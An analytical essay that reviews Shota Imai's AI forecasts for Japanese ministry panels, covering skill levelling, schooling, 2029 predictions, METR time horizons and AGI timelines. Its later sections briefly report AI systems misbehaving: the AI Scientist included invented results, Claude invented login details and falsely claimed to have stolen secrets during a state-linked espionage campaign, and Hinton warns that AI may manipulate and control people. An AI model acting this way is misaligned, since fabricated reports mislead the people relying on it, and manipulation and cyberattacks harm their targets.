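Several studies support levelling, the idea that AI helps less skilled workers most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT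 to a random half of a group of professionals doing writing tasks, and the weaker writers benefited most. In Japan, Kyogo Kanazawa and colleagues (2022) found that less skilled taxi drivers became about 7% more productive when they used software that predicted where passengers would be.

Other results conflict with these. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. Those who had been doing well improved further, while those who had been struggling did roughly 10% worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, found that the effect of AI on 758 management consultants depended on the task. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the weaker consultants' scores rose by 43% and the stronger ones' by 17%. On a task the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage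 points less likely to answer correctly than those without it.

AI seems to narrow the gap between less and more skilled people when the task is well defined and the AI's suggestions are usually right. The support assistant had learned from the company's best agents, so novices could follow its suggestions. The Kenyan owners had to decide which advice suited their business, and the AI adviser could not supply the judgement they lacked.

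Much of Imai's argument holds if his claims apply to different kinds of work, though he does not make this distinction himself. His claim that AI levels out ability fits problems that someone has already set, while his claim about the user fits finding problems and judging answers. In the Ito interview he estimated that anyone will be able to reach 60% to 80% of the required output with AI. On that estimate, ability still decides the remaining 20% to 40%, which may well be the part an employer pays for. His claim that ability differences will mean little for most people is harder to accept, unless most people's work consists of set problems.

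### A reply from the panel

At its third meeting, in September 2024, the panel received a written reply to the talk Shota Imai had given as an invited speaker. The agenda attributes the reply, *第2回までの議論についてのコメント* ("Comments on the Discussion up to the Second Meeting"), to "member Imai". The only member of that name in the ministry's outline of the panel is Mutsumi Imai, a professor at Keio University who studies how children learn language and concepts.

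She disputes that AI can create new knowledge, but most of the reply is about children. She says schools should teach "living knowledge", which pupils can transfer to new situations and extend, rather than a stock of fragments. In her slides, she adds that neither a human teacher nor an AI tutor can transplant this knowledge into a child's head. Children have to build it by connecting abstract ideas, such as a half or a third, to things they have experienced. She doubts that a chatbot can help with this, noting that ChatGPT had failed to say which of those two fractions is larger. That example is now out of date, but a correct answer would not show that an AI could teach a child what the fractions mean.

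Shota Imai worried that children might feel powerless when AI outperforms them in tests. Mutsumi Imai thinks they are more likely to be pleased to get answers from AI without effort, and that this could damage their whole attitude to learning.

An experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students partly supports her view. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some of them an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice. These students' practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% without significantly lowering exam scores, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the temptation through design.

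Her reply fully endorses two of Shota Imai's points but raises a difficulty for his main recommendation. She says that in a typical class, 60% to 70% of pupils lack a firm grasp of the knowledge taught in compulsory education. If so, most children already fail to meet his minimum requirement, and he does not explain how schools would help them meet it. In her slides, she puts the figure at about 70% and describes it as her impression from tests she has carried out, so it is a rough estimate.

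She also asked another panel member, whose non-profit Minna no Code runs an AI course for schools, whether he had reported only children's positive comments and how he would measure long-term effects. Minna no Code has since analysed more than 550,000 log entries from 17,418 pupils. According to a summary by Komaki City, pupils who used AI briefly mostly translated, looked up words and checked answers, while those who used it for 28 days or more came to treat it as a "learning partner". The analysis does not answer her question about long-term effects, because the logs record how pupils used AI and not what they learned. Classes that keep using it may also have had more enthusiastic teachers from the start.

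### What the ministry did next

The panel's summary of its discussions, *これまでの会議における主な御発表・御意見について*, names no speakers, but several passages follow Shota Imai's slides almost word for word. They include his survey of what AI could do in 2024, his list of its weaknesses, and his argument that AI's performance depends on the user, so compulsory education need teach only minimal AI literacy. The summary omits his claim that differences in ability will matter less and his fear that children will feel powerless. Mutsumi Imai's concerns are at least as prominent. The summary includes the question of what an already overloaded timetable would have to drop to make room for AI, and the concern that children may seek easy answers without understanding the concepts.

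The ministry published version 2.0 of its guideline in December 2024. It calls for human-centred use of AI and stronger teaching of information skills, which is compatible with both Imais' views. In practice, the ministry has mostly expanded AI use. Its June 2026 review reports that the number of pilot schools, including partner schools, rose from 66 in fiscal 2024 to 281 in fiscal 2025. That is still under 1% of Japan's schools. One speaker had already told the panel that pilot schools and the rest were completely different worlds.

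The curriculum may also go beyond Shota Imai's minimum. In April 2026 Tamami Imado, a member of the working group on information and technology, proposed teaching AI ethics, how language models work and the habit of checking facts in a continuous sequence from elementary to high school. The proposal is not yet policy. Imai would probably welcome the content, but teaching it would take up hours that he wanted for the ordinary subjects.

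## AGI and the speed of progress

Very little is on record about what the book says on AGI. Takahashi writes that Imai describes how he sees humanity's future alongside generative AI, but his review never mentions AGI. Imai's forecasts that include dates come from the two later talks, and there is no sign that the book contains them.

### Three forecasts for 2029

In his August 2024 slides for the education ministry, Imai set out what he expected AI to do within about five years:

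- It will surpass people in nearly all white-collar abilities, and LLMs will have the knowledge of a doctoral graduate in every field.
- It will do a considerable part of manual work.
- It will be able to do a considerable part of research in fields that need only a computer, such as computer science and mathematics.

Imai based the first forecast on scaling laws and agents that use tools. He supported the second by noting that robotics researchers were starting to prepare for large-scale training. He called all three personal guesses. He also thought it somewhat dishonest for a researcher to make predictions about AI more than five years ahead, since almost nobody in 2020 could have foreseen the generative AI boom of 2023.

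Ten months later, Imai said in the finance ministry slides that two of the three predictions had nearly come true within about a month. By his account, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released on 12 September 2024, had exceeded the level of doctoral graduates, and The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, had automated most of the research process six days after his talk. He said manual work was proving harder, though it too had advanced considerably in 2024.

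The wording of two of his forecasts had changed by then. The first was now only that AI would match doctoral graduates, without the claim that it would surpass people in nearly all white-collar abilities. In the third, "a considerable part" of digital research had become "most" of it. The first forecast had become easier to meet and the third harder, so he was probably just summarising loosely. But o1 should be judged against his original forecasts.

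*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 got about 77% right on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, while experts with doctorates got about 70%. The preview version that customers could use that September scored about 73%. These scores are impressive, given that Imai put the best models in the high fifties in his August slides. However, o1 scored 93% in physics but only 65% in chemistry, and GPQA covers only three sciences. OpenAI cautioned that the results did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. It also found that people did not prefer the preview version to its predecessor for some ordinary writing tasks.

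AI agents were even further from being able to do office work. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Frank Xu and colleagues built a simulated software company and gave agents 175 tasks in programming, finance, administration and similar areas. In the first round of tests, in December 2024, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks.

The AI Scientist was also less capable than Imai's scoring implies. It proposed an idea in machine learning, changed some existing code to test it, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, all for about $15. When Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It presented well-known techniques as new, its papers cited a median of five works, and some contained invented results. The researchers compared the output to that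 of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they also thought it remarkable that a complete paper needed only a few hours of human work.

In June 2025, Imai added that a top AI conference had recently accepted an AI-generated paper. The paper, generated by the second version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist, passed review for a workshop at the conference, where standards are lower than in the main programme. Sakana AI had submitted three papers and withdrew the one that was accepted, as agreed beforehand with the organisers. The company judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

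Neither forecast came true in 2024. As of the end of 2026, the third forecast has come true in the two fields Imai named. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The forecast took a little over two years to come true instead of six days, but did so well before Imai's deadline of 2029.

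The first forecast is not as far along. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compare AI work with that of an experienced colleague on tasks from 44 occupations. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human in about 71% of comparisons. These tasks come with clear instructions, which real office work often lacks. Even in programming, where AI is strong, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes, according to company figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Imai's forecast may well come true by 2029, but "nearly all" white-collar abilities is a demanding standard.

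Robots have made the least progress. In 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. The work was useful, but it was one task in one prepared place. Driving, if it counts as manual work, is the best evidence for Imai's forecast. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week in American cities. But Waymo has stopped driverless rides on freeways after trouble at a construction site. Cleaning, nursing care and most building work still depend on people, so automating a considerable part of manual work by 2029 would require much faster progress.

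### Can AI create new knowledge?

Mutsumi Imai, the Keio University professor on the education ministry's panel, rejected the first forecast outright. In her written reply, she argues that AI neither sees the essence of a problem nor tries to, does not look for problems of its own, and cannot bring together knowledge from distant fields in a flash of insight. She also argues that it cannot use existing knowledge because it has not solved the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter in a given situation. She concludes that AI cannot create new knowledge, though she accepts that it may become faster and more accurate than people at solving problems someone has set.

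The two Imais disagree less than this suggests, since Shota Imai also leaves it to people to find problems and judge the value of AI's answers. They do disagree about whether solving a problem someone else posed can create knowledge.

The mathematical results of 2026 show that she was wrong on that point. Nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true until it was proved that year. It is also hard to see how a system could have found the proof if it could not pick out relevant facts from existing mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

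But the analysis ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so mathematicians had already judged these worth solving. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the way, until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Shota Imai presents the research agent AlphaEvolve as a maker of new scientific discoveries. It can produce new knowledge, but it cannot choose which problems to work on. A person supplies the problem and a program that scores candidate solutions. A language model then proposes changes to the best candidates so far, and the system keeps those that score well. In 2025 this produced a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

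Even so, machines can pose some research problems. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that generated conjectures about networks, and mathematicians published papers proving or refuting them. Choosing a question whose answer will matter is difficult, and the AI Scientist did this badly when it mistook familiar techniques for new ideas. Mutsumi Imai's objection still applies to that choice. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists made a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that the real goal is understanding, for which solutions are only a proxy.

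Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher also at Keio, takes a position between the two. In *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* (2024), he says that AI cannot create ideas from nothing but helps people make something new by combining what they already know. Still, he thinks AI may eventually make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He expects tools to give way to autonomous systems that have their own purposes and choose their actions without detailed instructions. Such a system would presumably also have to choose problems.

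### Reading ten years as three

In the June 2025 slides, Imai says that, in his experience of forecasting, AI researchers' predictions almost always come true, and almost always sooner than they say. If a researcher expects something in ten years, he suggests that listeners think of three. He makes an exception for humanlike movement by real robots. He asks his audience to assume that everything in his own talk will also happen clearly earlier and on a larger scale than he says.

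He gives these examples:

- Tomaso Poggio of MIT said in 2014 that AI able to understand the content of an image was at least 20 years away. Imai considers this partly achieved in 2015.
- Imai's own teacher, whom he calls "Professor M" and who is clearly Matsuo, expected AI to understand language by about 2025. ChatGPT nearly did so in 2022.
- The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. Imai says AI had effectively passed it by 2024.
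- Max Tegmark of MIT listed relatively safe careers for his children, including teacher, doctor, lawyer, scientist and artist. Imai says generative AI has since made more than half of them the occupations most affected by AI.

Poggio's prediction is the clearest case, since Google researchers published a system that captioned photographs before the end of 2014. Kurzweil's case depends on which test is used. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but Kurzweil's well-known bet on his prediction requires two-hour interviews. Tegmark is a poor example because he was advising on which jobs machines would not soon take over, and a job can be strongly affected without disappearing. This is true of doctors and teachers, whom the Cabinet Office expects AI to assist.

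A more serious problem is that Imai chose the examples after he knew how they had turned out. A collection of forecasts that have already come true leaves out any that were too early. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Imai calls the summit of AI research, made such a forecast in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and radiologists are still in demand. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

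The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were even further off in 1958, when they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took almost four times as long to come true. Imai does say his rule applies especially to the period since deep learning, which would exclude this case but not Hinton's.

Surveys record predictions in advance, so they avoid picking examples in hindsight. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. The median prediction for writing a good high-school history essay was about ten years, or 2026. Chatbots could do it by 2023, which fits Imai's rule. The median for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker was under six years, and robots missed that date, which fits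 his exception.

The researchers also estimated that AI would take about 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. As of late 2026, AI has done much of this in ten years, even faster than Imai's ratio of ten to three. But the survey's definition also required the AI to come up with the theorems, so this milestone has not been fully reached. Imai's rule seems a reasonable correction for recent forecasts about digital tasks, but "almost always" is an exaggeration.

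### A month of work

Imai also passes on an estimate that between 2028 and 2031, AI might automate complex work that takes a person a month. The estimate comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

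In February 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. If the trend continues, the horizon after m months is:

H(m) = 1 hour × 2^(m/7)

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. To grow from one hour to 167, the horizon has to double about 7.4 times. At seven months per doubling, this takes about 52 months, until mid-2029, which is near the centre of the range Imai quotes.

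Progress has been faster since then. METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, almost four doublings in a year. Reaching 167 hours would take about 3.5 more doublings, which would last until early 2028 at the old pace of seven months per doubling, or until spring 2027 at four months. The estimate is very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the plausible range was six to 98 hours. But even starting from six hours, the horizon would reach 167 hours by the end of 2028 at the old pace, which is in the early part of Imai's range.

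Imai's rule would have been too optimistic here. Three-tenths of 52 months is about 16 months, which would have put month-long tasks in the middle of 2026. At the end of 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, still far short of a month.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an employer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes, a quarter of its horizon at 50%. Closing that gap takes two more doublings, or 14 months at the original pace. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. A month of office work involves unclear requests, colleagues who change their minds and knowledge that nobody has written down, so a model with a 167-hour horizon might still do it poorly.

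### When will AGI arrive?

Imai collected prominent people's estimates of when AGI would arrive. Hinton said five to 20 years. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said several years to a decade, and doubted that the methods behind current LLMs would be enough. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a few years to perhaps a decade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said 2026 at the earliest. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave 2030 or 2031, but for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rather than AGI.

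The last of the six is a professor at the University of Montreal who expected AGI in a few years to ten years. The slide labels him Yann LeCun as well, but the description fits Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton.

Tomohiro Inoue made a similar list in slides on the communications ministry's website. It includes Elon Musk, who expected AI more intelligent than the smartest human by 2026 at the latest, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI in 2027. Unlike Imai's slide, Inoue's slides define AGI, as AI that can do most of what an average worker can do on a computer. By that definition AGI seems fairly close, and some people using other definitions have already declared it achieved. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the Transformer and a founder of Sakana AI, says in an article by MUFG, the Japanese banking group, that LLMs have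 arguably achieved AGI if we take the term literally.

By late 2026, some people at the leading AI companies have moved their predictions for AGI closer. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. He sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

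Outsiders are much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Requiring AI to do this in every such occupation is a much stricter condition than Legg's or Inoue's, and the institute polled the panel in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. These differences probably explain part of the gap of more than 20 years, but perhaps not all of it.

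Imai gives reasons for trusting two of his sources. He describes Amodei as a trained scientist making a sincere forecast, unlike executives who have only fame or money. He says Aschenbrenner knows OpenAI from the inside but no longer works there, so he is not overpraising it. Imai doesn't mention that both men have a financial interest in AI. Amodei runs a company that sells it, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund in 2024 that bets on its growth. These interests don't necessarily make either of them wrong.

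Imai also simplifies what Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote. He says Aschenbrenner attributes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 simply to more computation, so that repeating the increase would produce an AI as good as an AI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner gives about as much credit to better algorithms, and also credits changes that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) does discuss lifespans of 150 years and a century of progress in biology compressed into five to ten years. But Amodei counts those five to ten years from the arrival of very powerful AI, whereas Imai counts them from the time he was writing.

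Aschenbrenner's argument then relies on AI speeding up its own development. Imai thought in June 2025 that this loop was beginning, because AlphaEvolve had improved the design of AI chips and the training of AI models. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve, said in October 2026 that its own progress was not accelerating significantly. A month later its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building the next AI models was a major factor in recent gains. The company's position is therefore unclear, and its results do not yet show the explosive loop that Aschenbrenner describes.

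### Dangers in the small print

The finance ministry slides mention several serious risks, but none of the 30 slides is mainly about them. Imai includes Hinton's warning that AI may eventually try to manipulate and control people in a list of five quotes, mostly about how capable AI is. Unemployment appears only in the last line of the talk. A list of things agents will become able to do ends with research worthy of a Nobel Prize, followed by cyber espionage and disinformation on a scale beyond human monitoring.

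Imai gives the benefits much more space, including a separate slide for Amodei's medical predictions. He expects AI to find drugs for intractable diseases, discover superconducting materials and make nuclear fusion work. Given progress so far, he says, it is not far-fetched to think that AI could solve most of the problems that have defeated humanity. As evidence, he cites AI's discovery of new strategies in the board game Go and its prediction of protein structures. But Go has a clear winner, and a model could learn from the protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. A fusion reactor also has to be designed, built and tested at great expense, and AI can speed up only part of that work.

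Imai's brief prediction of lengthy, accurate espionage partly came true soon afterwards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Accuracy was still lacking, since Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have stolen secrets that were public.

Imai says nothing about how to prevent any of this. Kurihara, writing for a similar official audience, at least warns that people must take care not to lose control of AI as it becomes more autonomous. Aschenbrenner devotes long chapters of *Situational Awareness* to protecting AI laboratories from spies and to controlling systems smarter than their makers. Imai introduces him as a former member of the OpenAI team working on how to control such systems, but quotes only his forecast of rapid progress.
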